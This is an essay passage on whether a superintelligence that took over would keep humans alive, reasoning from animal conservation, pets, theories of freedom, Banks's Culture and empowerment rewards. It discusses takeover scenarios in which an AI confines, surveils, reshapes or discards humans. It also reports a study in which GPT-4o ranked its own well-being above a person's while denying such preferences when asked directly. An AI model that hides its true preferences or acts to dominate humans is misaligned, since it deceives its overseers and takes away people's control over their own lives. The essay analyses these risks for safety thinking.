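Soares and Yudkowsky accept that humans need very little. In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they calculate that eight billion people, at about 100 watts each, run on 800 gigawatts. That is roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and the Earth receives one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. But most people could spare enough sugar to feed the nearest anthill, and they don't. Yudkowsky's essay compares the Earth's share of sunlight to $77 of Bernard Arnault's then-$170 billion fortune, which Arnault would not give to a stranger just because he could afford to.

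Leaving the Earth its sunlight would also take some effort. An AI might surround the Sun with solar collectors. To let sunlight through, it would have to keep open a gap that followed the Earth around its orbit, which would be hard. Heat from the collectors could also overheat the planet unless the AI aimed it elsewhere.

A simple example separates the cost from the motive. Suppose an AI expects to control resources worth a trillion units. Preserving the Earth costs it a billionth of them, or 1,000 units, and it values human survival at v units. It will pay if

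v > 1,000

An AI with v = 0 won't spend 1,000 units to keep people alive, and wouldn't spend even one. An AI with v = 10,000 will readily spend the 1,000. But if it thinks scanned people are just as good as living ones, it will choose the scans, which use only one unit.

An AI with more resources wouldn't necessarily be more willing to preserve humans. If it could control a thousand times as much, a delay that lost it a billionth of the total would lose it a million units instead of a thousand. An AI that still valued human survival at 10,000 units would not accept that delay.

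A reader's comment on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* makes the same objection, pointing out that a billionth of the reachable universe might be a whole galaxy. It compares the AI to a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents, and who buys only peaches rather than spending 1% of the budget on apples. The author replied that a slightly caring agent is, by definition, willing to give up a small share of what it has. People are often willing to do this, and few would kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. The main point in dispute is whether a machine would behave the same way.

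Musk's argument could supply the missing motive, because an agent that found humans interesting would have a reason to spend resources on sparing them. If sparing them took few enough resources, even a faint interest might save them. But a curious agent would choose whatever satisfied its curiosity with the fewest resources, which might be an archive rather than living humans.

### The many motives behind conservation

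People protect animals for many reasons besides curiosity. Tourists paid for many of the guards who protected mountain gorillas, and American law makes it hard for laboratories to take chimpanzees back. China treats the panda as a national symbol. Governments protect forests because people downstream need the water. *The Complexity of the Human–Animal Bond*, a review of research on how people relate to animals, describes empathy as an important influence on how much people care about conserving wildlife.

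When all these motives work together, we can't tell from the result what curiosity would have achieved alone. Few of them would apply to a machine. Human laws would constrain a superintelligence only if humans could enforce them, and it would not need clean water or pollinated crops. Soares and Yudkowsky suggest that it might boil off the oceans to cool its computers.

The evidence is more discouraging for animals that had the least protection besides human curiosity. Western chimpanzees declined despite decades of intensive research, and collectors paid for the killing of the last known pair of great auks. These cases are too few to show how often curiosity fails by itself, but they suggest that curiosity looks more effective than it is when the animals studied are also protected in many other ways.

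The chimpanzee is also an unusually favourable example, because people sympathise most with the species most closely related to them. *Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time* (Miralles, Raymond and Lecointre, 2019) measured this with photographs of 52 species, including humans, four plants and a fungus. Each participant saw 22 pairs of species. One group of 1,134 chose the species in each pair whose feelings they thought they understood better, and another group of 1,213 chose the one they would save from death.

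People chose a species less often the longer ago its ancestors separated from those of humans. The chance that people would claim to understand a species better than a randomly chosen alternative ranged from 12% to 91%, and the chance that they would save it ranged from 8% to 79%. Both measures levelled off for species that separated from the human line more than about 600 million years ago, such as jellyfish and plants.

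The two scores were strongly correlated (0.87, where 1 is a perfect correlation), but they sometimes differed. People were much less willing to save a tick than to save its relatives, and more willing to save an oak than other plants. Miralles and colleagues surveyed only Europeans, so people from other cultures may differ.

The paper suggests that people respond to visible features they share with a species, such as a head and a face, and that relatedness is a rough measure of how many they share. Humans and AI systems have no common ancestor, so on the study's scale they would be further apart than a person and an oak. But an AI that learned to think and speak from human writing might resemble people more than an oak does. The study also measured human feelings, and a machine may have none that resemblance could trigger.

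People can sympathize with distant species. Ragusa (2025), in *Why Humans Prefer Phylogenetically Closer Species*, reports that people often feel more compassion when they learn about the intelligence of octopuses or how fish care for their young. Such knowledge increases compassion in people who already have some. A superintelligence would know a great deal about human lives, but nobody knows whether that knowledge would create any compassion in a machine.

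### Keepers that can redesign what they keep

Zoos and reserves have to keep the animals that evolution produced, because nobody can yet build better ones. This limits how much even a meddling keeper can change them. But a superintelligence might alter humans or replace them with more interesting minds.

Domestic animals are a better guide to this danger than wild ones. Miralles and colleagues left domestic animals out of their study because people's sympathies and tastes may have guided their breeding. Breeders who were fond of pugs, for example, gave them flat faces because people found the look appealing, and many pugs have trouble breathing as a result. Breeders could only select among traits that appeared by chance over many generations, whereas a superintelligence might redesign a person directly.

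Soares thinks this could happen even if an AI were slightly kind. He argues that there are many ways to satisfy someone's preferences, and that people might agree to each of a series of changes and end up as something they would have rejected at the start. Christiano replies that ordinary kindness includes asking people what they want and trying something else if they object. Speech could then protect humans by letting them ask the AI to stop, which a pug cannot ask of its breeder. But an AI that was curious and not kind would have no reason to ask people what they want.

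Humans are also more dangerous to a superintelligence than gorillas are to humans. No park has had to restrict gorillas to stop them from creating a rival to people, but Soares points out in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. Even an AI that wanted humans to live might therefore watch them constantly or forbid them to do computer research.

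### Whether training passes on human sympathy

An AI that learned from human writing might acquire human sympathies along with human interests. Since 2025, several groups have tested how language models weigh human and animal lives.

Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, gave seven models tests that psychologists had already given to people. In one test, two boats were sinking and the model could save only one boat. The models nearly always saved a single human rather than dogs or pigs, even 100 of them. They favoured humans more strongly than American adults did.

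This evidence is less reassuring than it looks, because the models may have learned any of several rules. They may favour humans, whoever has the greatest mental ability, or even their own kind, as most human writers do. Human writing hardly distinguishes these rules, because humans wrote it and are the cleverest animals. A superintelligence would be cleverer than humans and of a different kind.

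Another test separated the effect of species from that of mental ability. In its scenario, a human and a chimpanzee were dying, and there was medicine for only one. When the two had equal mental abilities, all seven models were indifferent, while people favoured the human. When the chimpanzee had greater ability, five models chose the chimpanzee and the other two were indifferent. A superintelligence that favoured greater mental ability in this way would put other AIs ahead of humans.

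Jotautaitė and colleagues offer this interpretation only tentatively. Their questions emphasized mental ability, and the models might have given weight to any trait the questions emphasized. The tests were probably also in the models' training data.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, compared humans with AIs directly. They repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, then fitted a curve to the value of having N of something, such as lives saved in one country:

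U(N) = a ln N + b

If two groups have the same a but b is higher for one of them by 2.3a, one life in that group counts as much as ten in the other, because a ln 10 ≈ 2.3a. By this method, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. It also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, and the well-being of other AIs above that of some people. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny such preferences when asked about them directly.

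The researchers concluded that larger models have increasingly coherent values. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a loop, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. But *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested lacked a consistent ranking of seven moral principles, such as loyalty. GPT-5.2 came closest, but did not have one in every set of scenarios. The two tests used different questions, so a model might rank outcomes consistently and still apply moral principles inconsistently.

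### What the models do when kindness has a price

Actions may be better evidence than survey answers. In *HarvestBench*, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues (2026) had nine models drive tractors in a farming game. When an animal blocked the way, the model could run it over without using extra fuel or swerve, which usually took two extra units. In the researchers' example, a full tank held 208 units, and no tractor ever ran out.

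The instructions greatly affected how many animals the models killed. Six of the nine models reason before answering. When the instructions said that the drivers' morality would count towards their score, without mentioning animals, five of these six killed fewer than 6% of the animals they met. Without that line, all six killed more than 84%. The models almost never hit rocks, which would have damaged the tractor, so they understood the controls.

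This is a small version of the dispute about whether an agent will spare others when doing so takes few resources. Swerving used about 1% of a tank of fuel, and models with fuel to spare still did not swerve until they were given a reason. A single line was enough, even though it did not say what counted as moral. But its effect was fragile. Adding four lines about how the tractor worked raised the share of animals killed from 3% to 18% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 4% to 39% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

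All nine models ran over wild animals more often than farm animals. Brazilek and colleagues suspect that the models were protecting the farmer's property. Jotautaitė and colleagues had found the opposite bias in writing. The models they tested usually accepted statements about killing pigs or chickens but refused to continue ones about cats, dogs or dolphins. The two results may not conflict, since the wild animals in the first study included opossums and boars, which are less popular than dolphins. But they show that it is risky to predict what a model will do from what it writes.

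*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026), by a related team, tested ten models on travel booking requests that never mentioned animal welfare. The models avoided activities that exploit animals between 19% and 64.7% of the time, compared with 65% for choosing at random. They were partly being obedient, because the researchers had made a harmful activity the closest match to each request. When the instructions described a travel company that cared about people, animals and places, the avoidance rate rose by an average of 48 percentage points.

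The models tended to avoid activities whose cruelty had received publicity. They avoided swimming with dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time, but almost always booked the marine park in Orlando. The link between publicity and avoidance is uncertain because there were only 13 scenarios. If it is real, the models have inherited the human tendency to pay more attention to some animals than others, such as pandas over snails.

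### What these tests can show about later systems

The models have learned what human sympathy looks like, and some act on it when their instructions give them a reason to. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models' judgments about whom a self-driving car should spare are closer to people's. The human data came from 40 million decisions, some of which were between sparing humans and sparing animals. Agreement might continue to improve as models grow.

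Predicting human judgements is different from caring about the outcome. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) tried to separate compassion from imitation with 26 questions about unfamiliar situations, including encounters with fictional species. The questions were designed so that a model could not score well by refusing to discuss animals or by expressing sentiment. Using unfamiliar situations makes memorised answers less useful, but the test still measures only what a model says.

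Training can also change what models prefer. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model to match the choices of a simulated assembly of American citizens, and its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. A developer might use similar methods to strengthen a model's concern for humans, but later training might weaken that concern. None of these experiments tested a system that had real power over people and nothing to fear from them.

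### Which findings carry over

Animal cases apply best to a superintelligence when their warnings depend on logic or arithmetic. The extinction of the great auk is enough to show that interest does not guarantee survival, whoever is interested. A population that keeps growing in a fixed space becomes crowded, whether it consists of gorillas or people. A keeper that values a species more than its individual members may sacrifice some of them, as Copenhagen Zoo did when it killed the giraffe Marius.

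Successes in protecting animals are evidence about a superintelligence only if it would have similar motives for protecting humans. Mountain gorillas had tourists who paid to see them and vets who probably cared about them, but a machine might neither profit from humans nor care about them.

We cannot use the gorillas' growth rate or the elephants' short lives in zoos to predict how fast a human population would grow or how long people would live under a superintelligence. A superintelligence might cure diseases that no vet can treat. A single superintelligence could also prevent poaching, which people have failed to do in much of Africa, but rival superintelligences might fight over humans or the land they live on.

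No animal has ever explained its needs to a keeper that fully understood them and had the means to meet them all. Ishi, a Yahi man, came closer because he could talk to the anthropologists who kept him. But they could not cure his tuberculosis, and they listened to him partly because they were his friends.

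## Whether being well kept would be enough

Suppose a superintelligence does keep humans. It gives them a large, pleasant reserve, cures their diseases and harms nobody, and nearly everyone there is content. People who think that only welfare matters would find nothing wrong with this. Others would object, drawing on older arguments about slavery and the keeping of animals.

### The master who never interferes

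The philosopher Philip Pettit defends an idea of freedom that goes back to ancient Rome. He calls it *non-domination*, which means not being subject to someone else's unchecked power, even if they use it kindly. The standard example is a slave whose kind master gives no orders and punishes nobody. The slave can spend each day as he likes, but only while the master is willing to let him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* compares him with the slaves of an abusive master down the road. His life is clearly better than theirs, but it seems odd to call him freer.

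Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, defines domination more exactly as the power to interfere in another agent's choice more or less at will. Interfering includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it or lying about it. An employer who could sack a worker for her political opinions dominates her in this respect, even if he lets her say whatever she wants.

The main rival is freedom as *non-interference*, which the philosopher Isaiah Berlin defended. Berlin compared options to doors and thought people were free if the doors were open, including those they would never try. Pettit replies in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* that there may also be a doorkeeper who can shut any of them. He contrasts both views with that of Thomas Hobbes, who asked only whether something stops people from doing what they actually want.

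Two versions of the reserve, both with healthy and happy people, show how these views differ. In one, the gate is open but the keeper could shut it, and in the other, the gate is locked but nobody wants to leave.

| What matters | Gate open, but the keeper could shut it | Gate locked, but nobody wants to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare alone | Nothing is missing | Nothing is missing |
| Doing what one wants (Hobbes) | Free | Free |
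| Non-interference (Berlin) | Free | Unfree |
| Non-domination (Pettit) | Unfree | Unfree |

Safety that depends on one agent's goodwill lasts only as long as the goodwill does. If the keeper has a 1% chance each year of ceasing to be kind, the chance that it is still kind after a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. So even people who care only about welfare have a reason to want checks on the keeper. They have this reason even if non-domination is, as some critics say, just an obscure name for being safe from interference. Pettit thinks it is more than that, because even a master who is certain to stay kind dominates the people under its control.

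Unchecked power also affects how people behave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a slave who learns to read his master's moods and so suffers less interference. If freedom were non-interference, he would become freer each time he learned a new way to please. Humans who had to stay interesting to a superintelligence would be in his position. By Pettit's test, people are free if they can look others in the eye without reason to fear or defer to them because of their power to interfere.

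It is unclear whether anyone could pass this test with a superintelligence. On one account, power is unchecked unless the people subject to it control it. In Pettit's example, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only at 24 hours' notice. Bob can refuse her a drink tonight without dominating her, because he is following her instructions. A superintelligence would be like Bob only if humans had given it instructions it could not set aside. Musk expects humans will not control AI. If he is right, nobody on the reserve would be fully free by Pettit's standard, however well the AI behaved.

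Domination comes in degrees, so a standard that every superintelligence fails can still help in choosing between them. An AI that other AIs could restrain would dominate humans less than one with no rivals, provided the others were willing to restrain it.

Niko Kolodny, another philosopher, thinks the more serious wrong is to rank below another person. He thinks only individual human beings can stand in this relation, so an AI keeper would not make anyone inferior in his sense. But he accepts that being subject to an alien power may also be objectionable.

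### What the dispute over pets adds

*Pets, Power and Legitimacy* (Healey and Pepper, 2025) reports that more than half of the world's people live with a pet. Owners decide where the animal sleeps, what it eats and whether it breeds. Many owners love their pets, so pets are probably the closest existing case to a well-kept human.

Gary Francione, a law professor, argues that keeping pets would be wrong even if the law stopped treating them as property. LSE's *Pets and Dependency* explains that he objects because domestication made animals docile and trusting, and so almost entirely dependent on people. He thinks people should bring no more domestic animals into existence but should look after those that already exist. In *Pets* (2012), he urges readers to adopt or foster animals because "they are here now and they need our care".

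This argument would condemn a superintelligence that bred humans to be docile, but Francione's remedy would then mean human extinction, with the last generation living in comfort and having no children. It would be better for the keeper to release humans who had once governed themselves, though after many generations on the reserve they might no longer know how to live without it.

In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka reject Francione's conclusion. They argue that dependence is not degrading in itself, since everyone depends on others in infancy and some people do all their lives. They think domestic animals should be citizens, with a right to live in the community and laws that take account of their good. The animals would also have a say in the rules, with help from people who know them well enough to interpret what they want. Donaldson and Kymlicka treat wild animals more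 like sovereign nations, whose territory outsiders should respect.

Allen and von Essen, in *Neo-Republicanism as a Route to Animal Non-Domination*, connect this kind of community with Pettit's idea of freedom. They want to liberate animals from human domination, but not from all contact with humans. Humans could be citizens alongside a superintelligence more easily than dogs can be alongside people, because humans can speak for themselves. But this would do little for them if the superintelligence could ignore what they said. Sovereignty would resemble Brazil's and India's no-contact policies toward isolated peoples, and would also depend on the stronger side's restraint.

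Healey and Pepper think that even good pet owners have power they should not have. They argue first that only the interests of those subject to power, not the ruler's, can justify it. By this rule, the fascination Musk hopes for could not justify a keeper's power over humans, even if the humans did well. Healey and Pepper also object that pets lose control over their own bodies and surroundings, and that dependence exposes them to unnecessary risks of serious harm. Pets have no real chance to leave, so nobody can defend the arrangement as their choice.

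The philosopher Benjamin Rossi thinks animals lack the interest in autonomy that makes it wrong in itself to own a human being. If he is right, a dog can have everything that matters to it under a kind owner but a human cannot, so a dog's contentment is poor evidence that humans should accept a similar life.

### When contentment misleads

In Aesop's fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. Philosophers call this an *adaptive preference*, one that someone forms because the alternatives are out of reach rather than because they are worse. Pettit uses Berlin's example of a prisoner who wants to escape. If freedom meant being able to do what one wants, the prisoner could become free by learning to like prison.

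Suppose the keeper of a locked reserve asks everyone each year whether they want to leave. In the first year, 80% say yes. Sixty years later, hardly anyone remembers life outside, and only 5% say yes. The drop could mean that the reserve has become a wonderful place, but it could also mean that people have given up hope or do not know what they are missing. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) imagines a surveillance state that bans advanced AI research and deletes the idea of superintelligence from its records. Most of its people do not regret the loss because they have never heard of the technology.

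*Is It Ethical to Keep Pets*, an essay by an opponent of pet-keeping, makes a similar claim about animals. It accepts that pets can be happy and loving, but says that humans have made them complacent through training and domestication. A superintelligence might change human preferences much faster, for example by deciding what children learn.

Adapting to one's circumstances is not always a mistake. A runner who loses a leg may come to love swimming, and her pleasure is just as real for having begun with an accident. If welfare consists only of feeling happy, people who have adapted to the reserve are doing well. Their answers are misleading mainly about autonomy, because they cannot show what people would choose if they were free to leave.

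It is also dangerous to dismiss what people say they want. Berlin warned that rulers who claim to know people's "real" wishes can use them to justify coercion. A keeper could tell people who wanted to leave that they had not thought it through. The keeper would do better to open the gate and see what people did, as zoo staff have done with pandas, after telling them honestly what was outside. If people stayed, that would be much better evidence than a survey, unless the keeper had already shaped what they wanted.

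### The case for a guardian

Some people would knowingly accept a keeper. Parents whose child is dying might gladly give up some independence for a cure. Self-governing humans have also fought wars and caused famines, and a superintelligence might prevent both. People already let others who know more decide for them, as patients do when they agree to surgery under anaesthetic.

Parents, the usual example of good guardians, have a great deal of unchecked power over their children, yet few people would want to abolish the family. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that a relationship can be valuable as a whole even if some parts of it aren't good. Laws that gave children rights reduced their parents' power and left families better off. Similarly, a reserve with excellent medicine might be better still if its residents could appeal against the keeper's decisions.

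But the entry also accepts that freedom from domination is one good among others and can conflict with them. Someone could value this freedom and still reasonably trade part of it for safety or health. This is a better defence of the reserve than the claim that a kind keeper takes nothing away.

The comparison with parents and surgeons is limited, however, because children grow up and patients wake, whereas humans might never catch up with a superintelligence. People who accept a guardian also cannot consent for their neighbours, or for grandchildren born on the reserve. This problem would largely disappear if people could join and leave the reserve freely, but it would remain if the reserve were the whole planet.

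It is hard to say how many people would accept being well kept. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes Tegmark's "benevolent dictator" scenario, in which an AI enforces strict rules and most people approve of it, but they approve because Tegmark wrote the scenario that way. When he discussed his scenarios with friends, they disagreed about which were desirable, and those who liked one usually found something in it that bothered them.

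### The zookeeper and the Culture

Tegmark's zookeeper scenario is close to what critics of Musk fear. An all-powerful AI keeps some humans for much the same reason that people keep pandas in zoos and old computers in museums, "as an entertaining curiosity". It gives them food, safety and just enough variety to make them interesting to watch. Tegmark points out that people design zoos to make humans rather than pandas happy, so he expects the kept humans to live less fulfilling lives than they could.

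Nothing protects these humans except that keeping them takes few resources and the AI still wants to watch them. It may keep only enough people to breed. They can complain, but they cannot leave or refuse what the AI decides.

Tegmark describes a second way a human zoo could arise. People design an AI to keep at least a billion humans safe and happy, and it confines them in a "happiness factory" with drugs and virtual reality. These humans are safer than the first group because the AI's goal includes their welfare, but that goal does not cover their freedom, so the AI has no reason to let them out.

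In a gentler scenario, the "protector god", the AI makes people happy while preserving their feeling that they control their own destiny. It hides so well that many doubt it exists. People would know of no reason to complain, but Pettit holds that they can be unfree without realising it. Someone might later learn that the AI could have overruled every choice they had made.

In his interview with Patel and Collison, Musk named a different future, the Culture of Iain Banks's novels, as probably the closest to a good one. The Culture is a civilisation of about thirty trillion people who live for three or four centuries and lack nothing. Most live on enormous artificial habitats, usually run by powerful AIs called Minds. Banks explains how this society works in his 1994 essay *A few notes on The Culture*.

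The Minds are curious, as Musk would want. Their designers made them want to experience and understand things, and Banks thinks a uniform universe would bore them. But they are mostly curious about the unexplored galaxy. Starships can run without humans, whose status aboard is "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". Banks suggests that AIs might agree to help the civilisation that created them, and that its designers could make this more likely. The Culture's humans therefore seem to owe their good lives more to the Minds' goodwill than to being interesting.

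The humans can refuse some things. Any citizen can propose a referendum, and each human or machine the result would affect has one vote. But machines usually carry out the decisions, and on a starship even the most arrogant Mind will "at least pretend to listen" when its guests suggest a detour.

People in the Culture can also leave, unlike the humans in Tegmark's zoo, though they lose access to the Culture's technology. A branch of the Culture called Contact supervises their entry into another civilisation and may interfere if it sees fit. Before one war, ships and habitats voted separately on whether to fight. Those that voted against declared themselves neutral, and many of their people later chose not to rejoin.

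However, little protects their freedom. The Culture has manners instead of laws, and The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* describes Minds that monitor every inhabitant to ensure contentment. Banks argues that people in space are hard to control because a ship or habitat can support itself and break away. But passengers cannot break away from a Mind while living on the ship it controls. By Pettit's standard, the humans of the Culture have a kind master, although other Minds might restrain it.

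In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky says the problem with the Culture is the Minds. He imagines a fan who admits that the Minds use humans as pawns in the novels and thinks a better society would outlaw this. He compares the Minds to Aslan, the godlike lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories, and points out that the children could have led the armies without him. Yudkowsky's complaint would remain even if the Minds never interfered, because they can do everything important better than humans can. Banks himself writes that a life of enjoyment alone would feel slightly empty, and that the Culture's humans need Contact's good works to feel useful.

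### Rewarding an AI for giving people choices

Researchers have also tried to make human choice part of an AI's goal. They often use *empowerment*, the maximum information that an agent's actions can carry about its future states. Here the agent is the human whom the AI is helping. In the notation of *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the empowerment of a person in state s is

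E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s), where I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

A is the person's action, S′ is the state that follows, and the maximum is over all the ways the person could choose among actions. H measures uncertainty. The first term is large when many different futures are possible, and the second is small when each action has a predictable result. Empowerment is therefore high when people can reliably bring about many different outcomes.

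If every action has a certain result, the formula reduces to log₂ N, where N is the number of different outcomes that the person can reach. Suppose someone takes five actions. On a floor of squares, each action is a step in one of four directions or a pause:

| Situation | Possible outcomes | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Chained to one square | 1 | 0 bits |
| In the middle of a fenced area of nine squares | 9 | 3.2 bits |
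| On open ground | 61 | 5.9 bits |
| In a locked cell, with a keypad that plays a different film for each five-digit code | 100,000 | 16.6 bits |

The fence lowers empowerment even if the person has no wish to cross it, so adaptive preferences do not distort this measure. But the measure has a serious weakness, shown in the last row: the locked cell gets the highest score because the formula counts outcomes regardless of whether they matter. A designer would have to decide which differences count, and might leave out something that people care about.

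*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) traces how researchers have applied empowerment to helping people. Salge and Polani proposed replacing Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics with three empowerment rules, one of which was to keep human empowerment high. In 2020, Du and colleagues rewarded an AI assistant for human empowerment, which they approximated by the variety of reachable end states. Myers and colleagues later trained assistants to increase the influence of people's actions on future states, without first working out what people wanted.

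*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies this to a language model that helps someone write. An action cannot carry more information than there was uncertainty about it. If one of two possible next words is 99% likely, the choice between them carries at most 0.08 bits. The researchers therefore trained the assistant to write the predictable parts of a text and leave the rest to the person. But predictable choices can matter a great deal. For example, an assistant that was 99% sure how someone would vote would not be entitled to cast the vote for them.

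Helping one person can also harm another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes an assistant whose learned behaviour disempowers a bystander. Without the assistant, the bystander's actions lead to many different futures, but with it they all lead to the same one. A superintelligence that empowered its owner could disempower everyone else in the same way. If it tried to empower everybody, it would have to decide what to do when one person's choices restricted another's.

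People also need to know which action does what. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* shows that relabelling can leave the total information unchanged while a decoder's success rate falls to zero. Similarly, if someone secretly rewired a lift so that each button led to the wrong floor, the buttons would still determine where the lift went, so the information would be the same, but passengers would not get where they wanted to go.

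Despite these failures, empowerment is closer to autonomy than interest is. A curious AI is rewarded for learning about people, so it may gain by confining some of them for an experiment. An AI rewarded for empowering those people would normally lose by confining them. Its reward also wouldn't fall just because they became predictable, since the original formula depends on what people could do, even if the AI knows what they will do. However, some assistants, including the one that helps people write, use a simpler measure based on what people are likely to do. That measure falls as people become predictable, which is also a weakness of curiosity.

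Empowerment doesn't measure welfare, since a person can have many options and be miserable in all of them. It is also the same whether an AI is unable to interfere with people or chooses not to, because their actions have the same results in both cases. In Berlin's terms, the formula rewards an AI for keeping doors open. Pettit would also want to limit the AI's power to close them, which would require a separate restriction.
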